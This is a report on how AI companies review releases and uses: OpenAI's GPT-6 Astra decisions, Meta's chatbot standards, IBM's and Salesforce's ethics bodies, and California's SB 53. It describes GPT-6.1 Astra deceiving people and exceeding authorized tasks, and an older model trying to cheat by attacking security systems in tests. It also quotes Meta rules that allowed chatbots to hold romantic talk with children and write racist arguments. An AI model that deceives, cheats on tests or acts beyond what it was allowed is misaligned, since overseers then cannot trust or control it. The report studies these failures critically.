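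On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and announced that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

Whether this complied with the framework depends on how strictly one reads "halt". OpenAI continued some work on Astra throughout August under tighter controls. It could reply that it only suspected a Critical rating then, and that the new controls were the safeguards the framework called for. The delay was real, and OpenAI says it was costly. But in less than four weeks, the company wrote the standard for a Critical model, tested Astra against it and declared that Astra had passed. Its September 1 announcement does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, whose job is to judge this question.

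### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day.

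Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking first. A Reuters summary of the Journal's report similarly described deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited The New York Times as also reporting that the model had not met safety standards.

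These were alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend rather than how much it can do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's methods: fixed sets of test questions, monitoring of models during training and use, and audits in which testers try to bring out bad behavior. OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the score it needed.

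The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had set a high standard. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date less than a month before it shelved the successor.

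It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but she may have made it, recommended it or only announced it. The framework gave the decision to Altman or someone he had designated. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release or whether the directors' committee took part.

There is some reason to think the shelving resulted from a rule. After the flattery episode, OpenAI had said that problems such as deception could block a launch, and Jain spoke of a bar that the model had failed to clear. The Preparedness Framework also supports this reading, although deception is not one of the capabilities it tracks. A model that can carry out serious cyberattacks might do so on its own if it ignores its instructions, so OpenAI required safeguards against unauthorized actions before releasing GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably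 at least as good at hacking, and a tendency to deceive people and exceed instructions would count heavily against it.

But none of these rules forced OpenAI to stop. When a model's own behavior is doubtful, the framework lets the company rely on other protections, such as monitors that interrupt harmful actions, and OpenAI already had such monitors for GPT-6 Astra. An executive who wanted the October launch could have argued that the monitors were good enough, and nobody below the board could have prevented the launch. The rules were also changing at the time. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe, on the same day it confirmed the shelving.

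The executives also had less to lose than usual. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a deceptive model that acted without permission could have badly damaged the company's reputation. The decision may still have been sincere, since a company can have both commercial and ethical reasons for caution. But we cannot infer from this case what OpenAI would do if its best model were a year old and a competitor had just overtaken it.

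The shelving is therefore best described as an executive choice based on tests that OpenAI took seriously. It is stronger evidence of restraint than anything in the two GPT-4o cases, because OpenAI gave up a planned release of a flagship model over its behavior before any member of the public complained. Only a case in which the group or the board stopped a launch that the leadership wanted would show that the process was binding. Such a case may exist without outsiders knowing, since OpenAI confirmed the shelving only after a newspaper reported it.

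OpenAI has since written in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The delay in this case was short, as a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, a few weeks after the shelved model's planned release date.

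## Meta's approval of rules for its chatbots

Staff from several departments at Meta approved rules that explicitly allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. This differs from OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, which happened partly because none of the launch tests measured flattery.

Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, described the rules in August 2025 after obtaining an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, which ran to more than 200 pages, defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It said that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

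### What the standards allowed

Much of the document consisted of examples marked acceptable or unacceptable. A chatbot was allowed to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that the child's body was a masterpiece, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

The rules on other subjects also combined a ban with a detailed exception. They forbade hate speech but allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue. It could draw a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not attacking her. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift covering her breasts with her hands, it could instead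 show her holding an enormous fish.

According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". This makes some sense because contractors who grade a chatbot's answers need to know which ones break the rules as well as which ones are best. But Meta was setting limits on what its own product could write. Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. Reviewers used to judging users' posts may have been too tolerant of the chatbot's answers.

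### Whether the departments approved the passages on children

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the examples about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which already prohibited content that sexualizes children. Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Stone acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to provide the new version of the rules.

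A Meta spokesperson gave a slightly different account in Semafor's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, describing the passages as erroneous notes added to the underlying policy document. If someone added them after the departments approved the document, the reviewers never accepted romantic conversations with children, and the failure was that nobody checked later changes. If the reviewers' version included the passages, several departments either missed them or agreed to them. Meta does not appear to have published the drafts that would show which happened. However, the passages do not look like a slip, because whoever wrote them distinguished between permitted and forbidden ways of describing a child's body.

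Meta also had reason to review its rules before Reuters contacted it. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages and included sexualized underage characters. In May, a coalition of 28 state attorneys general demanded answers from the company, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Taylor Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Address AI Sex Exploitation* (2025). The passages were still in the document in August. Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Meta about chatbots in September 2023, complained that the company revised the rules only because of the Reuters report.

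### What safety staff told executives

Some of Meta's safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots by January 2024, around the time Meta released them. The staff's messages became public two years later in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who accused Meta of failing to protect children on its platforms. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the filing.

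Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that creating romantic characters under 18 for adult users was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the chatbots and asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for".

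The filing contained no messages from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, so his position comes from other people's accounts. According to a February 2024 message, he thought that Meta should block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using underage characters for romance. He agreed with Sinha and Davis on the second point. But according to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasize choice and "non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". Staff were also working on romantic chatbots for users under 18.

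Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking. He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to prevent adults from creating underage romantic characters. Stone's response is a fair reading of the February message, but it does not address parental controls. The evidence on parental controls is thirdhand, because an employee was repeating what other managers said Zuckerberg had decided. If it is accurate, executives overrode staff who had asked for a specific safeguard.

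The reported instructions are also compatible with the standards that Reuters later obtained, since a ban on explicit conversations does not rule out "romantic or sensual" ones. No public evidence shows that the people who wrote the standards were following Zuckerberg, but any reviewers who knew he wanted fewer restrictions had less reason to propose new ones.

Arturo Béjar, who once led a user-protection team at Meta, made a broader accusation when he testified in August 2026 in a child safety case brought by a group of states. In NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he says a culture created by Zuckerberg made it "practically impossible" to deliver features that addressed safety and wellbeing. Béjar last worked for Meta in 2021, so he could describe how executives generally treated safety staff, but he had not seen the decisions about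 these chatbots from inside the company.

### The Senate inquiry and the New Mexico order

The day after the Reuters report, Hawley (2025), a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on crime, demanded from Meta every draft of the standards, the related safety reviews and anything senior leaders had received about the risks. He also asked who had decided to change the rules, and why. Four days later, he and nine other senators asked Meta which people or teams had to sign off on its policies for users under 18 (U.S. Senate, 2025).

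BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* reports that Zuckerberg declined to testify and that Meta handed over some documents but missed the deadline for the rest. There appears to be no full public answer to the question about sign-off on the chatbot rules.

According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Meta announced parental controls in October 2025, about a year and a half after the employee described its refusal to build them. In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

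The New Mexico case went to trial the following month. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million to address the harm. Most of the case concerned social media, so these sums do not measure the harm that chatbots did.

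The judge criticized Meta's approach to chatbots in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Meta had argued at length that adolescents often get around its age checks, yet it expressed "exasperated surprise" that they and other users did not use chatbots as intended. The judge found that the company should have expected misuse. He ordered it to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its chatbots, and adults from using them to simulate such conversations with a minor. The second requirement is close to what Sinha and Davis recommended in January 2024. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new measures, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

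### How shared sign-off can fail

Several departments and a senior ethicist approved the standards, but when many departments share an approval, each may consider only its own question. A lawyer considers whether a rule exposes the company to a lawsuit, a policy specialist whether the company could defend it to legislators, and an engineer whether contractors could apply it consistently. All three can approve a rule in good faith without anyone having decided whether a chatbot should flirt with a child. An ethicist ought to ask that question, but on receiving a 200-page document that the lawyers have already cleared, may assume that somebody else has dealt with it.

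Shared approval can also make each reviewer less careful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer solely responsible for a document catches a bad rule 60% of the time. If five reviewers work independently and with the same care, the rule gets past all of them about 1% of the time. But if each one relies on the other four and catches the rule only 20% of the time, it gets past them all about 33% of the time, which is hardly better than the 40% failure rate of one careful reviewer. A long list of approvals can therefore be weak evidence that anyone examined a rule closely.

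Objecting is also harder than approving. A reviewer who objects delays colleagues and has to argue with the team that wants the product. If a reviewer approves a bad rule, everyone else who signed shares the blame. A council that meets can reduce this problem, because members hear one another's doubts. It is unclear whether Meta's departments met to discuss the standards or approved them separately.

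This explanation is an inference from the list of approvals and the result, since the reviewers' comments are not public. It also does not fit everything that happened at Meta. Sinha objected to underage characters in writing, under his own name, and Davis supported the objection, so someone clearly took responsibility for it. The staff who wanted parental controls seem to have lacked power rather than a sense of responsibility. The two problems can reinforce each other, because once executives have rejected a safeguard, each department that later reviews the rules can treat the matter as settled.

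### Meta's automated risk review

Meta also has a company-wide process for judging the risks of new products and features. For years, human assessors carried out nearly all of these reviews, looking for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content. Product teams could not release an update until the assessors approved it. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the privacy reviews. It is unclear whether the chatbot standards went through this process in addition to the departmental sign-off.

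NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal* (May 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and sets requirements. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements before launch. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

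Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". Most changes to an app are small, and spending less time on routine updates gives assessors more time for difficult ones. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work, but that people would still need to check the system. However, the documents also showed that Meta was considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to describe as low-risk.

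Meta's defense depends on product teams recognizing which cases are new or complex. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A team that considers a romantic chatbot ordinary entertainment might never request human review.

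The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, linked the plan to the chatbot scandal in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* and argued that AI cannot accurately assess such risks. Meta expanded the automation in April and May 2025, more than a year after the chatbots' original release, so the automation cannot explain that release. Keeping human reviewers would not have been enough either, since people had approved the standards. But automation could make a bad rule more dangerous. A system that checked a new chatbot against Meta's written standards in June 2025 could have cleared romantic conversations with children, because the standards permitted them.

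Automated review makes it clearer who is responsible for a launch, an advantage over sign-off by many departments. However, that responsibility falls on the product team, which usually has the most to gain from launching. The change may affect users in the European Union less, because Meta announced internally that decisions about products and data there would remain with its European headquarters in Ireland.

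## IBM's AI Ethics Board and Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use

IBM and Salesforce sell AI mainly to businesses and governments, so their hard cases usually concern what a customer will do with it, whereas Meta's reviewers had to decide what the company's own chatbots could tell the public. For example, software that sorts incoming messages raises few concerns at a furniture shop, but at an immigration agency's tip line it may influence which homes officers visit. IBM's reviewers judge proposed uses one at a time, while Salesforce's mostly write general rules that every customer must follow.

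### The founding and leadership of IBM's board

Francesca Rossi became IBM's global leader for AI ethics in 2015. According to Fortune (2021), she gathered 40 colleagues to start the work, and their efforts eventually led to an internal board. Ganapini (2021), in *Responsible Use of Technology*, summarized a World Economic Forum case study of IBM and quoted the company's early plan for the board to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development and use of AI by IBM and its clients. IBM therefore seems to have expected the board to begin as an adviser and gain power later.

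IBM (2024) dates its AI Ethics Board to 2019, while the Reuters story on Euronews gives 2018. The earlier date may refer to a less formal version of the board, since IBM describes 2019 as the year the board received its mandate.

In 2021 IBM's board had about 20 members, all department leaders. By 2024 its members included a research fellow, a public policy specialist, the chief sustainability officer and the general manager in charge of data and AI software products. The general manager knows what customers are asking for but also has to sell them those products.

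The board's Risk Atlas, a catalog of more than 60 risks of generative AI and other models, is built into watsonx.governance, a product IBM sells to companies that need to oversee their AI. IBM therefore has a commercial reason to maintain a respected board and to describe it favorably. Much of the public information about the board comes from IBM or people who work with it. Ganapini, for example, disclosed that she was collaborating with a research team that Rossi led.

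Rossi's first co-chair was Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, who left for General Motors in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025). Rossi's current co-chair is Betsy Greytok, a lawyer in IBM's Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. According to a speaker biography from the research firm Gartner, Greytok previously handled legal questions for IBM's foundation model business, including questions about acquiring data. She should therefore know how IBM builds its models, but the board may have to review decisions she advised on.

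IBM has since renamed the body the Responsible Technology Board, and its work now extends to other technologies such as quantum computing. In 2021 members were already discussing implants and wearable devices that connect computers to the brain, which could help people with impaired movement but might also let hackers manipulate users' thoughts.

On the IBM website, Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us" but let people drive faster. This is a reasonable argument for early review, because a team that knows the rules can avoid expensive mistakes. But drivers also need brakes to stop, and the board restrains IBM only if it can refuse work the company wants.

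### How IBM assesses a proposal

Each IBM business unit has "focal points", employees who first examine the unit's AI projects for ethical problems. They can clear low-risk cases themselves. For a higher-risk case, they complete a formal risk assessment and escalate the case to the board (Reed, 2024, *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*). A volunteer network of employees elsewhere in the company promotes the same principles and contributes to the board's projects.

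Suppose a supermarket chain asks IBM's consultants for two systems, a chatbot that tells job applicants about shift times and a program that ranks the applicants. The focal point asks what data the developers will use, who will use each system, and whether someone could later use it for harm. The focal point then considers privacy law and industry regulations, followed by IBM's principles of fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness and privacy, and also looks up similar cases the board has already decided.

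The chatbot would probably go ahead at this stage. The ranking program could reject people unfairly, so the focal point would send it to the board, which might require a recruiter to read every application the program ranks low. IBM also keeps a list of uses that always need the board's approval, but it does not appear to have published the list, so outsiders can't tell whether hiring is on it.

Like Microsoft's Responsible AI Champs, the focal points work in the units whose projects they assess, which is a weakness. IBM partly addresses this by making the results of the board's reviews available to all its employees, according to IBM (2023). A consultant in another unit could notice that the board had approved one request after refusing a similar one, and ask why. Customers and the people the systems affect do not have the same access.

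Reed describes the board as a group that defines, maintains and "advises about" IBM's ethics policies, but IBM says it has "decision-making authority". The list of uses that need approval suggests that the board's decisions are binding in at least those cases. A Policy Advisory Committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board and presumably can overrule it. IBM does not appear to have disclosed any case in which the committee did so, or how many proposals the board has refused.

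IBM built much of this process by expanding its privacy program, which saved time because the program already had staff and procedures in each business unit. However, people who have spent years on privacy may notice a misuse of personal data sooner than they notice other harms, such as a system that leaves workers with unmanageable schedules.

### The request to detect fevers and masks

The board's best-known refusal of a customer came early in the covid-19 pandemic, when a client asked IBM to adapt face-recognition technology to spot people who had a fever or were wearing a face covering. The board declined on privacy grounds. Montgomery told Reuters it had concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on people's privacy, because no AI database would keep their photos.

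The board compared the proposal with a solution that did not involve AI and decided that a person at the door would do the job well enough. This meant giving up a sale during an emergency when many organizations wanted this kind of help. If the board had considered only whether IBM could make the system accurate and secure, a team of engineers could probably have found a way to do it.

The board's co-chair gave this account without naming the client or the value of the deal. As with Google's credit-scoring refusals, it is unclear what would have happened if executives or sales staff had pushed to take the work.

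The date of the refusal is also slightly uncertain. Reuters reports that IBM announced it was discontinuing its face-recognition service six months after the refusal. IBM made that announcement in June 2020, which would put the refusal before the pandemic. The gap was probably shorter, so the board was turning down at least some face-recognition work shortly before IBM publicly opposed it.

### The end of general-purpose face recognition

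On June 8, 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer sold general-purpose face-recognition software. Domus' *In the midst of protests, IBM cancels its facial recognition services* (2020) reported that he also supported police reform. ITPro's *IBM to kill its own facial recognition technology* quotes his call for a "national dialogue" on whether police should use face recognition at all. He wanted independent audits of bias tests for AI used by law enforcement.

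IBM's facial recognition program had drawn criticism for years before the company abandoned it. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software and found that IBM's had the largest accuracy gap between groups. It was 34.4 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traces the decision partly to this study. In 2019 critics also objected that IBM had trained its algorithms on almost a million Flickr photos without the consent of the people in them.

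The board's part in the withdrawal is harder to establish. In a summary of the World Economic Forum study, Ganapini cites IBM's willingness to rethink face recognition as evidence that the company takes ethics seriously in designing its technology, but does not say that the board made the decision. The board may have recommended the withdrawal, or Krishna may have decided with his senior executives and relied on the board's earlier work. The study was part of a series meant to share good practice, according to Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*, so its researchers had less reason to look for disagreements inside the company.

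IBM gave up a product in which it had invested heavily, but poor results in a famous study had damaged the product's reputation, and selling it to police had become much more controversial. Katie McInnis, a policy counsel at Consumer Reports, welcomed the decision but pointed out that private companies were still deciding how people would use the technology.

IBM later agreed to provide the British Home Office with a platform for one-to-many matching, which compares a person's photo with the images in a database. In September 2020 IBM had described this matching as the type of face recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", racial profiling or other human rights violations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM returns to facial recognition market*.

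IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti denied that the contract conflicted with the company's 2020 commitments. He said the platform was not used for mass surveillance and that it helped police and immigration services identify suspects from fingerprints and photos. Campaigners, including Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK, considered the work incompatible with those commitments.

Mufti's distinction is partly reasonable. Checking one suspect's photo against police records is less intrusive than scanning everyone who walks through a station, and a platform built for one government is arguably not a general-purpose product. But IBM's September 2020 warning was about one-to-many matching itself, which the Home Office platform performs. IBM does not appear to have said whether its board reviewed the contract. If the board approved it with safeguards, publishing them would have answered some of the criticism.

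### The border contract that led to Salesforce's office

Salesforce sells software for tracking customers, running marketing campaigns and answering complaints. In June 2018, some of its employees strongly objected to its contract with US Customs and Border Protection because the government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border. In an open letter to the chief executive, Marc Benioff, they wrote that "our core value of Equality is at stake" and asked him to reconsider the contract and speak out against the agency's practices.

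Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018) reported that Benioff kept the contract but said he was proud of the employees who protested. In July he announced a new Office of Ethical and Humane Use. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022) attributes the decision to his view that a central office could identify problems early, whereas responding to each dispute separately would be "ethics whack-a-mole".

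The office met part of the employees' request. Emily Witt, who helped write the letter, recalled that they had asked Salesforce to examine how people used all its products, and wanted changes to product design as well as rules on use. But the office did not address their objection to the border contract.

The new staff and a team of consultants drew up possible ethical principles based on international human rights agreements. Salesforce then asked all of its roughly 30,000 employees to rank them. This process produced five principles: human rights, privacy, safety, honesty and inclusion.

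Salesforce (2018) announced in December that Paula Goldman would lead the office as its first chief ethical and humane use officer. Goldman had run a technology and society program at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, and had been one of the first outside advisers to Salesforce's ethics council. She still held the title in February 2026, when Salesforce also listed her as an executive vice president of product.

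Her second title reflects a change in the reporting line. The office began inside Salesforce's Office of Equality, whose head had direct access to Benioff. Salesforce later moved it into the product development organization and combined it with teams working on AI ethics and accessibility. This let the staff change the software. Salesforce's marketing software, for example, now flags data such as age, race, gender and ZIP code that could lead to biased results. The move had the same drawback as Google's transfer of review staff to its AI laboratory, because it placed them among the people whose work they review.

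Goldman's staff also seem to have had limited power to require reviews. They encouraged product leaders to include ethics work in their annual goals, and suggested submitting a product for an ethics review as one such goal. If reviews usually started this way, a team could avoid one by not adopting the goal. However, the office meets a committee of the board of directors on privacy and ethical use every quarter, so Goldman can reach the directors without relying on the product managers.

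### How a complaint becomes a term of use

Much of the office's influence comes from Salesforce's acceptable use policy, which customers agree to follow when they buy its software. Employees can raise concerns by email, in a Slack channel, in a private consultation or through a confidential portal. Staff first consider how many people could be harmed and how badly, and check whether an existing rule covers the problem. If none does, they investigate.

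They ask five questions:

- How directly is Salesforce's technology linked to the harm?
- How strongly does the use conflict with the company's values and principles?
- How much would the proposed action reduce the harm?
- What legal and political issues does it raise around the world?
- What are other leading technology companies doing?

Asking about other companies can help reviewers find a workable rule, but it may also discourage them from acting first, and no company will act if each waits for the others.

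The staff then interview experts, hold focus groups and listen to people a decision would affect. They take a proposal to part of the Ethical Use Advisory Council, which is partly an internal review council and partly an outside panel. Its members include executives, ordinary employees and outside experts such as human rights advocates and academics. Salesforce pays the outside members and the employee members below vice president for their time, and has told them that the payment should not keep them from holding the company accountable.

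The full council meets quarterly, and smaller groups meet more often. They usually need several meetings to reach consensus, with more research in between. Waiting for consensus can improve a rule, but it may hide a serious minority objection from the executives who receive the final proposal.

In 2022, Benioff and his co-chief executive had final approval of rules. Press coverage from 2026 names Benioff alone as chief executive, so the decision is presumably now his. If he approves a rule, lawyers add it to the acceptable use policy, and sales and support staff explain it to affected customers. They try to help a customer who is breaking the rule to comply before taking stronger action.

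A term of use is easier to enforce than most internal ethics rules because it is part of a contract. Outsiders can also read it, unlike the results of IBM's reviews. But it restricts the customer rather than Salesforce, which can rewrite the policy or decide not to enforce it. Salesforce also has to find out when a customer breaks the rule, a problem Microsoft faced when a customer used its cloud service for surveillance.

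The World Economic Forum's study is the main source for this process, but it is not independent. Two of its four lead authors worked at Salesforce, which had also paid for two employees to join the Forum temporarily and lead the project behind the series. The study is useful for learning how Salesforce intended the office to work, but less so for learning how often executives rejected the office's advice.

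### The rule against online gun sales

In 2019 Salesforce prohibited customers from using its platform to sell assault weapons and related accessories online to individuals. (In the US, "assault weapons" usually means semi-automatic guns with certain military-style features.) The World Economic Forum presents the rule as a result of the council's guidance on the office's proposals.

The wording still allows much of the gun trade. For example, an outdoor shop that uses Salesforce for its website could keep selling tents online through Salesforce and assault rifles over the counter. It could also sell the rifles to a police department, which is not an individual. But to keep selling them to the public online, it would need another company's software.

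This fits the office's first question, because software that processes a gun sale has a fairly direct link to any harm later done with the gun. The office's question about effectiveness is harder to answer. The imaginary shop could switch to a competitor within months and sell just as many rifles, so the rule may have had little effect on gun violence. The rule's supporters could reply that Salesforce is responsible for what its own software does, even if a competitor would supply the shop instead.

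The rule is good evidence that Salesforce was willing to restrict a legal use of its software at some risk of losing customers. It applied to every customer, which made it harder for a large retailer to negotiate an exception. But Salesforce does not appear to have published how many customers changed what they sold or left, so we can't tell how much money it gave up. Benioff approved the rule, or at least did not stop it, so it does not show that the office could win a disagreement with him.

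Salesforce has also declined to sell face recognition. The World Economic Forum's account of the office does not describe that decision, and it is unclear whether the council recommended it or what revenue was at stake.

### The dispute over immigration enforcement

The disagreement that led Salesforce to create the office returned in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the border agency and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), was an established Salesforce customer. In October, employees and others signed an open letter to Benioff, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*.

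A larger protest followed in February 2026. At a company event in Las Vegas, Benioff asked employees who had come from abroad to stand, then joked that ICE agents were in the building to monitor them. 404 Media's *Marc Benioff Jokes ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees* quotes "The room groaned" and other shocked messages from the company's Slack channels.

More than 1,400 employees supported a new letter to Benioff that month. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) reported that they wanted him to cancel all potential business with ICE. The joke had prompted the letter, but the letter was mainly about what Salesforce was trying to sell to ICE. HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the signers were "deeply troubled" by press reports that the company had offered AI to help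 ICE quickly hire 10,000 new agents and vet tip-line reports.

These two proposals differ in how directly they could lead to harm. Recruitment software would be several steps removed from any wrongful arrest, since ICE would still have to train the agents and decide what they did. But if software that vets tips wrongly rated a neighbor's malicious report as credible, officers might question or detain someone because of it. Salesforce's human rights principle concerns the direct use of its technology, so a reviewer could consistently allow the recruitment software and refuse the vetting software, or require a trained person to read every tip. Microsoft's reviewers made a similar distinction between a police agency's requests.

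Salesforce does not appear to have said whether Goldman's office or the advisory council privately examined either proposal. The World Economic Forum's study describes the office's process as setting policy for products rather than judging individual customers, so such a sale could easily go ahead without either body's involvement. Employees could report a concern, and the office could recommend a new rule on immigration enforcement, but the published process did not require a salesperson to consult the office before approaching ICE.

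General rules are more predictable for customers and reduce the danger that executives will favor agencies whose politics they like. Salesforce could also argue that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how to enforce immigration law. But the office exists because employees objected to one government customer, and eight years later employees with a similar objection again wrote to Benioff.

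Benioff does not appear to have publicly agreed to the 2026 demand, and protesters were still pressing him months later. On September 1, students of Thích Nhất Hạnh, a Buddhist teacher who had influenced Benioff, took an open letter to Salesforce Plaza in San Francisco asking him to end the company's contracts with ICE (Madrid-Lilly, 2026, *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action*). Two weeks later, union organizers and activists protested at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Some of them still believed Benioff would fight for progressive causes, despite his jokes and his closeness to President Trump, according to Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026).

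### What each body can refuse

| | IBM's board | Salesforce's office and council |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A focal point escalates a project, or the use is on a list that requires approval | The office's research or an employee's complaint identifies a problem |
| What the reviewers judge | Usually one proposed use | Usually a rule for all customers |
| What they can do | Approve a use, require safeguards or refuse it | Recommend a rule to management |
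| Who can overrule them | Presumably the Policy Advisory Committee | The chief executive |

IBM's board has more power over individual deals than Salesforce's office does. It can refuse a customer without persuading the chief executive to adopt a general policy, and the fever-detection case suggests it has used this power. Its decisions are harder for outsiders to check, and the Home Office contract shows that a public commitment can still allow work that critics thought it had ruled out.

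Salesforce's reviewers can have a wider effect when management agrees with them, since a single term of use applies to thousands of customers, but they are in a weaker position when management wants the sale. No published rule required a review of the ICE proposals, and no reviewer is known to have objected, so on the public evidence management neither bypassed nor overrode them. Salesforce could require its office to review any AI sale that might affect a person's liberty or legal status, as Microsoft's sensitive-use rules already do. Benioff would still make the final decision, but only after hearing from his own reviewers.

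## Laws and agreements on internal review

For years, an AI company that skipped its own release review usually broke only its own rules. That changed in California on January 1, 2026, when a state law, SB 53, took effect. New York's law starts in January 2027. The European Union has a code of practice on how companies should divide responsibility for AI risks, and six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. These measures differ in whether they make skipping a review illegal, require the company to report it, or leave embarrassment as the only consequence.

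### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control. These duties do not cover how a company reviews credit scoring or romantic chatbots.

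A covered company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Two of the framework's ten required subjects are directly relevant to review councils. The company must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that makes sure this happens. But the company chooses the arrangements, so it doesn't need a council and can let the chief executive overrule one if it exists.

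SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators by the time they release a new frontier model. A delay like the one before Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably be illegal for a model above the law's computing threshold. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption is unlikely to cover a model open to the public.

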